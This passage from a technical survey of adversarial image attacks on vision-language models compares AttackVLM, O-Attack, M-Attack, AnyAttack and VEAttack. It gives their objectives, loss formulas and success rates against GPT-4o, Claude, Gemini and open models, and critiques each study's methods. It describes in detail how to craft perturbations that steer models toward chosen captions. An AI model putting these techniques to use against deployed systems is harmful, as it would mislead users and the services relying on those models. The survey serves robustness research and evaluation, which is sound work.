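| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

The picture target scored higher than the text target on all six victim models, but both should be compared with the scores of clean images, whose descriptions are unrelated to the target. On LLaVA, the two attacks raised the score by 0.009 and 0.012 over this baseline, so neither had much effect. The largest gap between the two targets, on BLIP, is doubtful because the text-target scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical for every encoder, which may be a copying error. The scores are also average similarities, so they do not measure how often an attack succeeded.

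Zhao and colleagues suggest that the text target overfits the surrogate, and the surrogate scores give a hint of how. An image with a similarity of 0.570 to a sentence matches it nearly twice as well as a picture of what the sentence describes. CLIP-style models place images and captions in somewhat separate regions of the embedding space, so an image can only get that close to a caption by leaving the region where ordinary images lie. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*. Given 100 reference points, four simple anomaly detectors ranked images matched to a single text as about the most unusual of all. A language model trained on the embeddings of ordinary pictures may not interpret such an embedding as the target sentence.

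The last column of the table adds a second stage, in which the attacker queries the victim with random variations of the image and estimates a gradient from its outputs. This is no longer a pure transfer attack, but it shows that perturbations within the same budget can steer these models. On Img2Prompt, the score rose from 0.476 to 0.791, so the search on the surrogate had missed perturbations that worked better on the victim.

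### What a fixed sentence constrains

In both objectives, the target sentence sets a point in the surrogate's embedding space, and the victim does not have to output the sentence word for word. That point depends on the sentence's wording as well as its subject. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of wording on ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE, three models that match images to text but do not write captions. They distinguish between an attacker who knows the exact text that the system will compare with the image and one who knows only the concept. An image computed to match "A photo of an elephant" ranked first in a search for that phrase but much lower in a search for "A walking elephant".

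When tested on wordings the attacker had not seen, attacks aimed at a single sentence succeeded 93.2% of the time in classification, where the texts are class descriptions that closely resemble one another. In retrieval, where the texts are search queries and the image has to rank first, they succeeded 46.5% of the time. On MS-COCO captions, which vary more, they succeeded 9.6% to 29.4% of the time, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues raised this range to 30.7% to 87.1% by maximizing the average similarity to 50 captions containing the same keyword.

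A short calculation based on their analysis shows why averaging helps. Suppose the embeddings of all possible wordings are scaled to length 1, and their average has length m. An image that exactly matches one random wording has an expected similarity of m² to another. An image that points in the direction of the average has an expected similarity of m to a random wording, which is higher because m is below 1. For three common concepts in MS-COCO, the cosine between a random caption and the average direction was 0.66, which is an estimate of m. The expected similarity is therefore 0.44 when the image matches a single caption and 0.66 when it matches the average direction.

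Choosing the target sentence carefully makes up only part of the difference. The most central of 5,000 captions had a cosine of 0.79 with the average direction, which gives an expected similarity of about 0.52. Using that caption as the target raised the success rate from 14.1% to 18.1%, compared with 49.0% for the averaging attack.

Most of these experiments are white-box, but Zhang and colleagues also tested 12 surrogate-victim pairs on ImageNet. Attacks using a single text succeeded on 25% to 35% of images, and attacks using several texts succeeded on 31% to 44%. Using several texts improved the success rate for every pair. The attacker had apparently not seen the victims' class descriptions either, so the improvement may come from covering more wordings as well as from better transfer between models.

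In these tests, picture targets did much worse than text targets, averaging 37.3% success in classification and zero in retrieval. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their victim models use the embedding differently. A search system compares the embedding directly with the query, so a text-matched image can outscore every genuine photograph. A picture-matched image scores at best about as well as a real picture of the target, so it will rarely come first. A captioning model instead has to generate text from the embedding, which is easier if the embedding resembles that of an ordinary image.

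### Combining text and picture targets

A generated picture also contains details that the sentence does not mention. In *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (2026), Huang, Luo and colleagues describe a target sentence about a cart piled with luggage. The picture generated from it had a city in the background, and the attack that matched this picture led to a caption about a sailboat mast and a distorted cityscape. They consider the text a cleaner statement of the goal but a weaker guide when used alone. Matching a picture can steer the search towards the wrong content, while matching a text can produce changes that raise the surrogate's score without affecting the victim.

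Huang and colleagues compared the two targets in attacks on GPT-4o, using three CLIP surrogates, random crops of the images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the similarity between GPT-4o's caption and the target sentence above 0.3.

| Target | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Text only | 74% |
| Picture only | 82% |
| Weighted sum of both gradients | 92% |
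| Weighted sum after removing conflicts | 96% |

In the same study, AttackVLM used one surrogate at a time and succeeded on GPT-4o at most 6% of the time. The picture-only attack has the same kind of target, so its much higher success rate comes mainly from the additional surrogates and the crops. The text-only attack also improved, so a target sentence does not necessarily make an attack transfer poorly.

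Huang and colleagues tested whether the picture and text targets conflict by measuring the cosine between their gradients during the combined search. The gradients pointed in opposing directions for 15.5% of the images at the first step, 76.5% by step 150 and 83.5% by step 299. They think the search first produces the broad content on which the two targets agree, then works on visual details that the sentence does not support.

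Some of this conflict would arise with any two different targets. The combined search follows 0.7 times the picture gradient plus 0.3 times the text gradient. At a point where no small change improves the combined score, that sum is zero, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The budget prevents the search from reaching such a point, but one would still expect the gradients to oppose each other more as the search approaches a compromise. The measurements alone therefore do not show that irrelevant details cause the conflict.

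The proposed remedy changes the picture gradient g_I only when it opposes the text gradient g_T, by removing the opposing component:

g_I − ((g_I · g_T) / ‖g_T‖²) · g_T

The remainder is perpendicular to g_T, so it has no effect on the text objective to first order. This accounts for the small rise from 92% to 96%. Huang and colleagues selected 200 images, but every success rate they report is an even percentage, which suggests that the rates come from only 50 images. If so, the improvement amounts to two images.

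### Success rates on frontier models

O-Attack has the strongest recent results. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 24 models. Each target is a photograph with five captions written by a language model, so the attacker aims at a scene rather than a fixed sentence. The victim model describes both the perturbed image and the target photograph, and a language model rates how similar the two descriptions are. The attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.5.

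The table compares O-Attack with M-Attack, an earlier method that uses the same three CLIP surrogates and only a picture target.

| Victim | M-Attack, 16/255 | O-Attack, 16/255 | O-Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% | 52% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 85.7% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 83.2% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 79.7% | 25% |
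| Average | 39.7% | 81.4% | 47.7% |

With the larger budget, O-Attack's success rate averaged 77.1% on the ten models that Nie and colleagues class as frontier models and 81.7% on the other 14. The rates ranged from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on a version of LLaVA. "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1" seem to refer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are not the largest models in their families. In a test on the newer GPT-5.5, the rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, so more reasoning did not protect the model.

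M-Attack's picture-only method succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o and 29.1% of the time on GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 study also used a stricter threshold and compared different texts, so the drop does not show that newer models are harder to attack.

Descriptions can vary considerably and still be rated above 0.5. In one example, a perturbed photograph of a butterfly led many models to describe a person in bed with cats, but they disagreed about the number of cats. Besides changing captions, O-Attack cut six models' average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1% when Nie and colleagues asked them questions about the original photographs.

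Unlike AttackVLM, O-Attack compares images and captions at several late layers of each surrogate, not only the last. It also adds dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogate at each step, much like the random pruning that Su and colleagues used on classifiers. Finally, it adds a penalty for perturbations whose scores vary widely between surrogates and crops, because these may depend on one model's peculiarities.

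Its use of text is different too. If c is a caption of the original photograph and s a caption of the target, the text part of the score is

E(x + δ) · (T(s) − T(c))

Whatever T(s) and T(c) have in common cancels out here, so an image doesn't score higher just by moving towards the region where all captions lie. This removes one way a plain text target could reward a change unrelated to the sentence's content.

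Text guidance raised the average success rate on the six models in the table from 64.2% to 81.4%. In a simpler version without the additional layers or dropout, it raised the average only from 59.8% to 60.7%, so the benefit of a text target evidently depends on the rest of the attack. The reduced versions' rates on each model are all whole percentages, so they may come from about 100 images instead of 1,000, and differences of a few points mean little.

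### Do similar late layers explain the transfer?

Nie and colleagues chose to use several late layers after comparing models with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. Let X and Y contain the two layers' outputs for the same images, with one row per image and the average of each column subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

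where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if the layers agree, up to an overall scale, on how every pair of images is related, and lower the less they agree. Rotating one layer's coordinates leaves it unchanged. That makes CKA a sensible measure for this purpose, because *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proved that two models can differ by such a rotation internally and still respond identically to changed pixels.

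Nie and colleagues used 1,000 captioned photographs to compare the last five layers of two CLIP surrogates with those of LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. For the larger CLIP model and InternVL-3.5, some pairs of slightly earlier layers had higher CKA similarity than the final pair. Within the surrogates, image and text representations also matched well across a block of late layers, although CLIP's training aligns them only at the output.

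These measurements suggest that the attack transfers because separately trained models represent the content of photographs in similar ways. A perturbation that makes a picture of a butterfly resemble a bedroom throughout CLIP's late layers may therefore do the same in another encoder. An attack on the last layer alone can instead exploit properties specific to that layer. The ablation results are consistent with this explanation, since adding late image layers raised average success from 60.7% to 71.2% with text guidance but no dropout.

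A simpler explanation for the same improvement is that attacking several layers, like attacking several surrogates, may make it harder for the search to overfit any one of them, whether or not they resemble the victim's layers. Dropout, which has no particular connection with layers that the models share, added another ten points. Nie and colleagues also measured CKA only on clean images and for only two victims, neither among the ten frontier models. Two layers can represent ordinary photographs similarly and still respond differently to a perturbation, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that CKA alone does not establish transfer. A more direct test would be to attack one layer at a time and check whether success on each victim rises with the CKA between that layer and the victim's.

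When Zhao and colleagues gave a captioning model AttackVLM's perturbations without the photographs, its captions had nothing to do with the target. In three examples from Nie and colleagues, perturbations from the newer O-Attack show recognizable outlines of the target scene when amplified. If that is typical, O-Attack transfers better partly because it faintly adds visible features of the target that most vision models must recognize to perform their tasks. Three examples are too few to establish this, but it fits the earlier finding that slightly robust classifiers, which rely more on such features, are better surrogates.

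Targeted attacks can therefore now transfer well, as long as the target is a scene and the victim model may describe it in its own words. The weak results of 2023 were largely due to the attacks' search methods, since later attacks with the same kind of target succeed on most images. Some of the progress depends on a larger perturbation budget, because at AttackVLM's 8/255 even O-Attack succeeds on slightly less than half of the images. None of these attacks had to make an unseen captioning model produce an exact sentence, which is a much narrower goal.

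## AnyAttack: learning perturbations without preset targets

AttackVLM, M-Attack and O-Attack all run a new search for every photograph they alter. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, instead trained a generator that turns any picture into a noise pattern. When the attacker adds the noise to an unrelated photograph, a vision encoder should respond as if it were seeing the picture. The training images came from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and the training ignored the captions. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied the wording of captions.)

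AnyAttack's generator learns without preset targets, but an attacker who uses it still chooses a target. Its best results also depend heavily on extra surrogate models, which are unrelated to how targets are chosen.

### Three objectives compared

Let x be the photograph that the attacker alters, x′ a picture to imitate, E the surrogate's image encoder and G the generator.

| Strategy | Quantity to minimize | What the attacker adjusts |
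|---|---|---|
| Target label t | J(F(x + δ), t) | One perturbation δ |
| Target picture x′ | d(E(x + δ), E(x′)) | One perturbation δ |
| AnyAttack | d(E(x + G(E(x′))), E(x′)), averaged over many pairs of x and x′ | The weights of G |

Zhang and colleagues call the first two strategies supervised and their own unsupervised. Every training example in their method still has a target picture, but it is simply the next picture in the dataset, so nobody has to choose or label it. Their formula seems to contain no target because x stands for the picture to imitate and x_r for the photograph that carries the noise. When every row uses the same symbols, the second and third rows contain the same distance.

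The generator receives only E(x′), so its noise doesn't depend on the photograph x. The same pattern has to work on any photograph, which makes it a universal perturbation for that target. A separate search for each photograph can find a different pattern each time.

### The contrastive loss on a batch of three

For the main training stage, Zhang and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which minimizes the distance in the last row and also compares each altered image with the other pictures in the batch. Minimizing the distance alone would be enough to train a generator.

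Suppose a batch contains pictures of a dog, a bridge and a pizza. The surrogate, CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, turns them into embeddings z₁, z₂ and z₃, each with 512 numbers and scaled to length 1. The generator makes a noise pattern from each embedding. The training program then shuffles the pictures, so that the dog noise goes on the bridge, the bridge noise on the pizza and the pizza noise on the dog. The encoder turns these altered images into embeddings a₁, a₂ and a₃, numbered by their noise. With n = 3, the loss is

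L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln( exp(zᵢ · aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · aⱼ/τ) )

The fraction is the correct match's share of the total. The temperature τ controls how strongly the share depends on differences in similarity. The table shows the dog's share at three stages of training, calculated from invented similarities to the dog's embedding.

| Stage | Dog noise on bridge | Bridge noise on pizza | Pizza noise on dog | Correct share, τ = 1 | Correct share, τ = 0.07 |
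|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 27.4% | 0.08% |
| Partly trained | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| Trained | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40.3% | 97.3% |

At first the noise has no effect, so the image most similar to the dog is the dog photograph itself, even though it carries the pizza noise. The generator can reduce the loss by making the dog noise look more like a dog to the encoder, or by making the pizza noise hide the dog more thoroughly. A plain cosine loss for the dog would reward only the first change. The contrastive loss also penalizes a generator that moves every image to the same point, because the correct share would then be one third at any temperature.

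Zhang and colleagues lowered τ from 1 to 0.07 over the first 10,000 of 520,000 training steps. At τ = 0.07, the untrained generator's strongest wrong match accounts for 99.8% of the total, so training concentrates on the strongest wrong matches. Each batch had 600 pictures on each of three processors. If every step used all three, the generator processed about 936 million pictures, or more than two passes through the dataset. The program shuffled each batch five times, so every noise pattern had to work on five pictures at once.

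They then fine-tuned the generator for each test dataset with one of two losses. The cosine loss only brings each altered image closer to its target. The bidirectional loss averages the contrastive loss above with its reverse, which compares each altered image with all the original pictures. In some versions they also added two auxiliary surrogates at this stage, ViT-B/16 and a larger vision transformer called EVA, both image classifiers trained on ImageNet.

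### The attacker's choice of target

An attacker picks a target picture, feeds its embedding to the generator, and adds the resulting noise to a photograph. The attack succeeds only if the victim treats the altered photograph as the chosen picture, so it is a targeted attack. Zhang and colleagues subtitled the work *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language Models Toward Any Images* in the CVPR conference programme.

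Because AnyAttack trains without preset targets, its generator can target any picture, whereas some earlier generators needed separate training for each target class. A search such as AttackVLM can also target any picture, but it has to start again each time, so AnyAttack's advantage over AttackVLM is speed.

For a given photograph and target picture, the success set is the same whichever method the attacker uses. The explored set may be smaller with AnyAttack, because the trained generator returns one noise pattern for each embedding. An attacker who wanted only to cause an error could pick target pictures at random, much as Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted tries one wrong class after another, but each perturbation would still aim at a specific picture.

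*AnyAttack*'s generator accepts pictures, not sentences, so an attacker who wants a particular output first needs a picture that the victim would describe that way. The generator receives this picture only as 512 numbers. The developers therefore go beyond what the generator does when they claim on the project page that *AnyAttack* can make a model produce any specified output. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticizes attacks that match a single overall embedding because they lose detail. Such attacks cannot, for instance, change a car without changing its background.

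### Retrieval results, with one surrogate and with three

The main test added noise to ImageNet photographs, using MS-COCO pictures as targets. The victims were three CLIP encoders other than the surrogate. For each altered image, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the victim ranked the target picture's captions among the top 1, 5 or 10, and whether those captions retrieved the altered image. The score is the average of the six success rates, in per cent.

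Zhang and colleagues compared AnyAttack with AttackVLM and two attacks designed for classifiers, SU and SASD-WS. They changed both classifier attacks to match a target picture instead of a label. SU searches for a perturbation that also works on crops of the image, and in this comparison it used the same CLIP surrogate as AnyAttack. SASD-WS uses a surrogate that the attack's developers retrained to produce more transferable perturbations. For SU and SASD-WS, the table gives the better of two versions on each victim model.

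| Attack | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, picture target | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| SU | 20.9 | 12.3 | 10.9 |
| SASD-WS | 19.7 | 15.2 | 14.6 |
| AnyAttack, cosine loss | 22.6 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| AnyAttack, bidirectional loss | 26.2 | 17.3 | 15.2 |
| AnyAttack, cosine loss, auxiliary surrogates | 25.8 | 27.2 | 27.1 |
| AnyAttack, bidirectional loss, auxiliary surrogates | 35.9 | 33.7 | 33.2 |

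AttackVLM's scores are no better than guessing. The paper reports using 1,000 images per task, but every caption-retrieval rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests it used 500. With 500 images and five captions each, a random ranking would score about 1.1. Beating AttackVLM by a factor of more than 30 is therefore weak evidence of AnyAttack's strength.

SU is the most informative baseline because it shares AnyAttack's surrogate and also uses a target picture with no label. The cosine version of AnyAttack beats SU by only 1.7 points on ViT-B/16, which could be chance with 500 images, and by 3.8 and 2.5 points on the two larger encoders. These gains come from training on many pictures rather than from dropping labels, which SU also does. Some of the improvement may come from fine-tuning on MS-COCO, the source of the target pictures. In the first version of the paper, AnyAttack also beats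 the best baseline by 2 to 5 points on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs.

The other changes matter more. On ViT-B/16, switching from the cosine loss to the bidirectional loss adds 3.7 points, and adding the auxiliary surrogates while keeping the cosine loss adds 3.3. Making both changes adds 13.3, so they reinforce each other. On the larger encoders, the surrogates account for most of the improvement. They add 11.2 and 13.8 points under the cosine loss, while the bidirectional loss alone adds less than 2. The auxiliary surrogates share the victims' basic designs, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, which may have helped.

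None of the baselines received the auxiliary surrogates. Liu and colleagues had found that attacking several classifiers at once greatly improves a separate search for each image, so they might have improved SU too. The full version's lead of 15 to 19 points over the best baseline therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the generator.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a generator from scratch on the test dataset, and it did much worse than the pretrained one. This is good evidence that the LAION training helped. But neither generator had preset targets, so the comparison measures the effect of more and broader training data. Isolating the effect of target-free training would require training two generators on the same pictures, one with a fixed list of targets and one without, and testing both on targets from the list. The paper has no such comparison. Target-free training clearly does make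 more data usable, because far more unlabelled pictures are available than labelled ones.

### Classification and captions

The effect of the auxiliary surrogates is even clearer on other tasks. SNLI-VE tests whether a model can tell if a sentence follows from an image. On this task, an attack succeeds if the victim accepts the target's description as matching the altered photograph. For captions, Zhang and colleagues compared the victim's answer with human captions of the target picture. The table reports this comparison as a CIDEr score, which measures shared wording. Good captioning models score over 100 on ordinary MS-COCO photographs. All AnyAttack results in the table use the cosine loss.

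| Test | SU | SASD-WS | AnyAttack, one surrogate | AnyAttack, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE, accuracy | 13.7% | 24.8% | 17.5% | 44.8% |
| InstructBLIP, CIDEr | 6.0 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| BLIP-2, CIDEr | 5.0 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| BLIP, CIDEr | 8.7 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, CIDEr | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

With one surrogate, AnyAttack scores below SASD-WS on every row and below SU on two. With three surrogates, it has the best score on every row, although its lead on BLIP is small. Zhang and colleagues say that the three-surrogate version is best on every captioning measure, but on BLIP-2 SASD-WS has a better score on BLEU-4, which counts matching four-word phrases. All the CIDEr scores are low in absolute terms, and the altered photographs often moved the captions towards the target without making the victim model describe it well.

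### Commercial models

Zhang and colleagues tested 100 target pictures on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. They showed each model an altered photograph with a text and asked whether the text was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant. They counted "highly relevant" and "partially relevant" as successes.

By this measure, AnyAttack with auxiliary surrogates succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini and 38% on GPT-4o mini. The better SASD-WS version for each model reached 5% on Gemini and 28% on GPT-4o mini, while SU reached at most 12% and AttackVLM at most 2%. With only 100 pictures, the ten-point lead over SASD-WS on GPT-4o mini is uncertain. The test is lenient, because the question supplies the text and an answer that it is only partially relevant counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of success, and they tested AnyAttack only with the auxiliary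 surrogates.

The evidence for Claude and Microsoft Copilot is a set of selected examples from their public web interfaces. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues made the adversarial images with the pretrained generator alone and asked the models to describe them. The examples show that the generator can sometimes fool a commercial model before any fine-tuning, but they don't show how often this happens.

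### Later comparisons

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared AnyAttack with their own M-Attack. As in the O-Attack tests, a language model rated the similarity of the victim model's descriptions from 0 to 1. With 100 images and a success threshold of 0.3, AnyAttack succeeded on 42% for GPT-4o, 48% for Gemini 2.0 and 23% for Claude 3.5. M-Attack reached 95%, 78% and 29%. None of the other earlier attacks exceeded 9%.

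AnyAttack's success rate depends heavily on the threshold. Li and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o with 1,000 images.

| Similarity above | AnyAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 86.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 39.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 5.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removes about 80% of AnyAttack's successes but only 29% of M-Attack's. Under the rating model's instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that two texts share a general theme but describe different things. Most of AnyAttack's successes on GPT-4o fell in this range. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack succeeded slightly more often than M-Attack at 0.3 (21.1% against 19.4%) and slightly less often at 0.5.

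In a second comparison, *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports AnyAttack's success rates at a threshold of 0.5 as 4% to 8% on five commercial models and 8% to 38% on six open ones, with the highest rates on the two LLaVA models. Its rates for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 exactly match those of Li and colleagues at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the two papers probably share these measurements rather than replicating them independently.

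The results of Jia and colleagues also suggest that the surrogate matters a lot. With AnyAttack's main surrogate, ViT-B/32, AttackVLM succeeded on 5.3% of images for GPT-4o, not far below AnyAttack's 8.2%. With a much larger CLIP model trained on LAION data, AttackVLM reached 39.7%. If this is right, a plain search with a better surrogate easily beats AnyAttack on GPT-4o, although it reached only 0.3% on Claude 3.5. But Li and colleagues found that the same attack with the same larger surrogate succeeded just 2% of the time on GPT-4o, even at the easier threshold of 0.3, where Jia and colleagues report 69.9%. Different image samples are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

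M-Attack's advantage comes only partly from its surrogates. In the test by Li and colleagues, it still succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o without the large LAION model, but most of its attacks failed without random crops. With a smaller perturbation budget of 8/255, M-Attack succeeded on 82% of images and AnyAttack on 13%.

Li and colleagues describe AnyAttack's noise as template-like and easy to notice. It changes each colour value by about 77% of the allowed maximum on average, compared with 48% for M-Attack. The template-like look fits the generator's design, since noise that does not depend on the photograph cannot follow its textures or edges. But AnyAttack produces the noise in a single pass through the generator, while M-Attack needs 300 steps for each image.

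Many AnyAttack attempts that missed their target still disrupted the victim model. When the attack failed on Gemini 2.0, 76% of the answers were vague, using words like "blurry" or "abstract", compared with 13% on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Some of these vague answers might count as successes for an attacker without a target, and researchers have since used AnyAttack as a baseline in an untargeted evaluation.

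## Untargeted attacks on vision-language models

A photograph can have many correct descriptions, so anyone testing an untargeted attack on a vision-language model has to decide which changes to a caption count as errors. That decision affects both how strong the attack looks and the evidence for the claim that attacks on these models work better without a target.

### When a caption counts as wrong

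Li, Yang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, presented at USENIX Security 2026, illustrate the problem with a photograph of a black bird eating an apple in a pot of dirt. After a targeted attack, the victim model describes a black bird pecking at a piece of food in a bowl. The apple has become "food", but the caption still fits the picture. After an untargeted attack, the model describes a person in a boat with a large crocodile on top of it. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who built M-Attack.)

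Counting shared words does not reliably separate the two cases. When Li and colleagues ran AttackVLM against the model MiniCPM-o, the CIDEr score rose from 47.6 to 57.8, which would normally suggest better captions. They also had GPT-4o score how closely each caption matched the meaning of human captions of the same photograph, and this score fell from 79.6 to 61.3 out of 100. They told GPT-4o to base 40% of the score on the main objects, 30% on actions and relationships, 20% on attributes such as colour and number, and 10% on fluency.

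Li and colleagues count a caption's meaning as broken if it scores below 50, because over 95% of captions for unaltered photographs score higher. That is true of five of their seven open models, but for MiniGPT-4, about 19% of the captions for unaltered photographs fall below 50. The table shows how the results on QwenVL2.5-7B change with the threshold. FOA is the targeted attack of Jia and colleagues, and MABA is the untargeted Modality Alignment Breaking Attack that Li and colleagues propose.

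| Captions scoring | No attack | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | FOA | MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75 | 19.9% | 55.5% | 62.7% | 74.7% | 88.9% |
| Below 50 | 2.2% | 26.3% | 37.1% | 49.9% | 76.4% |
| Below 25 | 0.1% | 9.0% | 15.3% | 27.1% | 53.8% |

The attacks rank in the same order at every threshold, but MABA's lead over FOA grows from a factor of 1.2 to 2.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* uses a yes-or-no rule instead. A language model is given the unaltered photograph and the victim model's caption, and judges whether the caption could reasonably describe the photograph, even if it leaves things out. A caption that calls an apple "food" would probably pass. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 98 of 100 captions, but two Gemini models agreed on only 84. The same attack's success rate could therefore differ by up to 16 percentage points depending on which of the two Gemini models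 is the judge. The test did not compare the models' verdicts with human ones.

Short answers are closer to labels, but a model can often give them without relying much on the picture. Across the models Li and colleagues tested, MABA lowered average accuracy only from 82.7% to 68.7% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right about half the time. On questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.6%.

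Attack success rates can also include a model's ordinary mistakes. For questions, *Grounding-Driven Attack* defines success as changing a right answer to a wrong one, which an unaltered photograph cannot do. Yet it reports an average success rate of 41.4% for unaltered photographs and 64.5% for its own attack, so the rates evidently include questions that the models get wrong without an attack.

### Displacing the encoder's output

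The simplest untargeted attacks ignore captions while computing the perturbation and only push the vision encoder's output away from where it was. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, looked at which part of that output to push. CLIP's encoder cuts a picture into patches and produces one embedding for each patch, plus a class embedding that summarizes the whole picture. CLIP matches the class embedding to captions, but vision-language models typically pass the patch embeddings to the adapter. If P(x) stands for all the patch embeddings of x, VEAttack's objective is

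minimize cos(P(x + δ), P(x)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the main experiments, the attacker has the victim model's own encoder. The experiments therefore test whether damaging the encoder's output makes the model's answers worse, not whether the attack transfers to another encoder. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the average CIDEr score of three models on MS-COCO fell from 104.8 to 5.8. Their accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, fell from 33.3% to 8.1%.

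The choice of embeddings to displace made a large difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 115.5 without an attack. Displacing only the class embedding lowered this to 25.5, displacing both kinds to 10.5, and displacing only the patch embeddings to 7.1. On MiniGPT-4, however, the class-embedding attack lowered the score more than VEAttack did, to 5.4 compared with 10.0, although the accompanying text describes VEAttack as consistently better. Mei and colleagues label the class-embedding attack "AttackVLM-ii", a name that Li and colleagues use for AttackVLM's targeted version, which moves the image towards another picture.

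Mei and colleagues also prove that the damage cannot vanish in a linear adapter. If the adapter multiplies the embeddings by a matrix W, and the attack moves them by a total distance D, the language model's input moves by at least

σ_min(W) · D

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction. They measured 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The bound concerns the size of the change and does not guarantee a wrong answer. It also applies only loosely to LLaVA-1.5, whose adapter has two layers with a nonlinear step between them.

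An attack that leaves out the text does measurably better when one perturbation has to work for several tasks. The table compares VEAttack with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Here APGD uses gradients through the whole model to raise the loss on the correct text. Both attacks target LLaVA-1.5-7B, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Perturbation computed on | MS-COCO captions, CIDEr | VQAv2 questions, accuracy | OK-VQA questions, accuracy |
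|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5% | 58.9% |
| Correct captions | 13.1 | 45.9% | 25.7% |
| Correct VQAv2 answers | 58.5 | 25.3% | 41.7% |
| Correct OK-VQA answers | 43.8 | 53.3% | 14.6% |
| Encoder output only (VEAttack) | 7.1 | 38.4% | 21.9% |

VEAttack does more damage on each task than any APGD perturbation computed for a different task. On both question sets, however, APGD is stronger when it uses the correct answers to those questions. VEAttack's advantage across tasks comes from not tying the perturbation to one reference text, or from attacking the encoder alone. It can't come from dropping a target, because all the attacks in the table are untargeted.

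Transfer to unrelated encoders is much weaker. Mei and colleagues tested it with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their surrogates were CLIP, FARE (an adversarially trained version of CLIP), and the encoders of two vision-language models. The table gives CIDEr scores on MS-COCO.

| Surrogate | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 132.3 | 138.5 | 115.5 |
| CLIP | 124.9 | 131.2 | – |
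| FARE | 88.0 | 101.4 | – |
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 9.1 | 131.8 | 114.5 |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | 128.3 | 19.3 | 119.4 |

Perturbations made with the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL badly damage their own models but barely affect the others. One score under attack is slightly higher than the score without an attack, probably because the two were measured on different samples of images. Perturbations made with ordinary CLIP work hardly better against these two models. Those made with FARE work clearly better, and they lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 8.9, while those from ordinary CLIP lowered it to 55.2. This agrees with the earlier finding that adversarially trained classifiers can be better surrogates.

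Mei and colleagues suggest that training on large, specific datasets gives the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL specialized representations. As evidence, they plot patch embeddings from three encoders in two dimensions, and each encoder's embeddings form a separate cluster. The plot is weak evidence, because two encoders whose embeddings differ only by a rotation could also form separate clusters, even though pixel perturbations would transfer perfectly between them.

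### Do models rely on different parts of the picture?

*Grounding-Driven Attack* attributes much of the failed transfer to models relying on different image patches. A displacement attack concentrates on the patches that matter most to the surrogate, so it has little effect on a victim that relies on others. To test this, the study took the 20% of patches that mattered most to each of two models and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either set.

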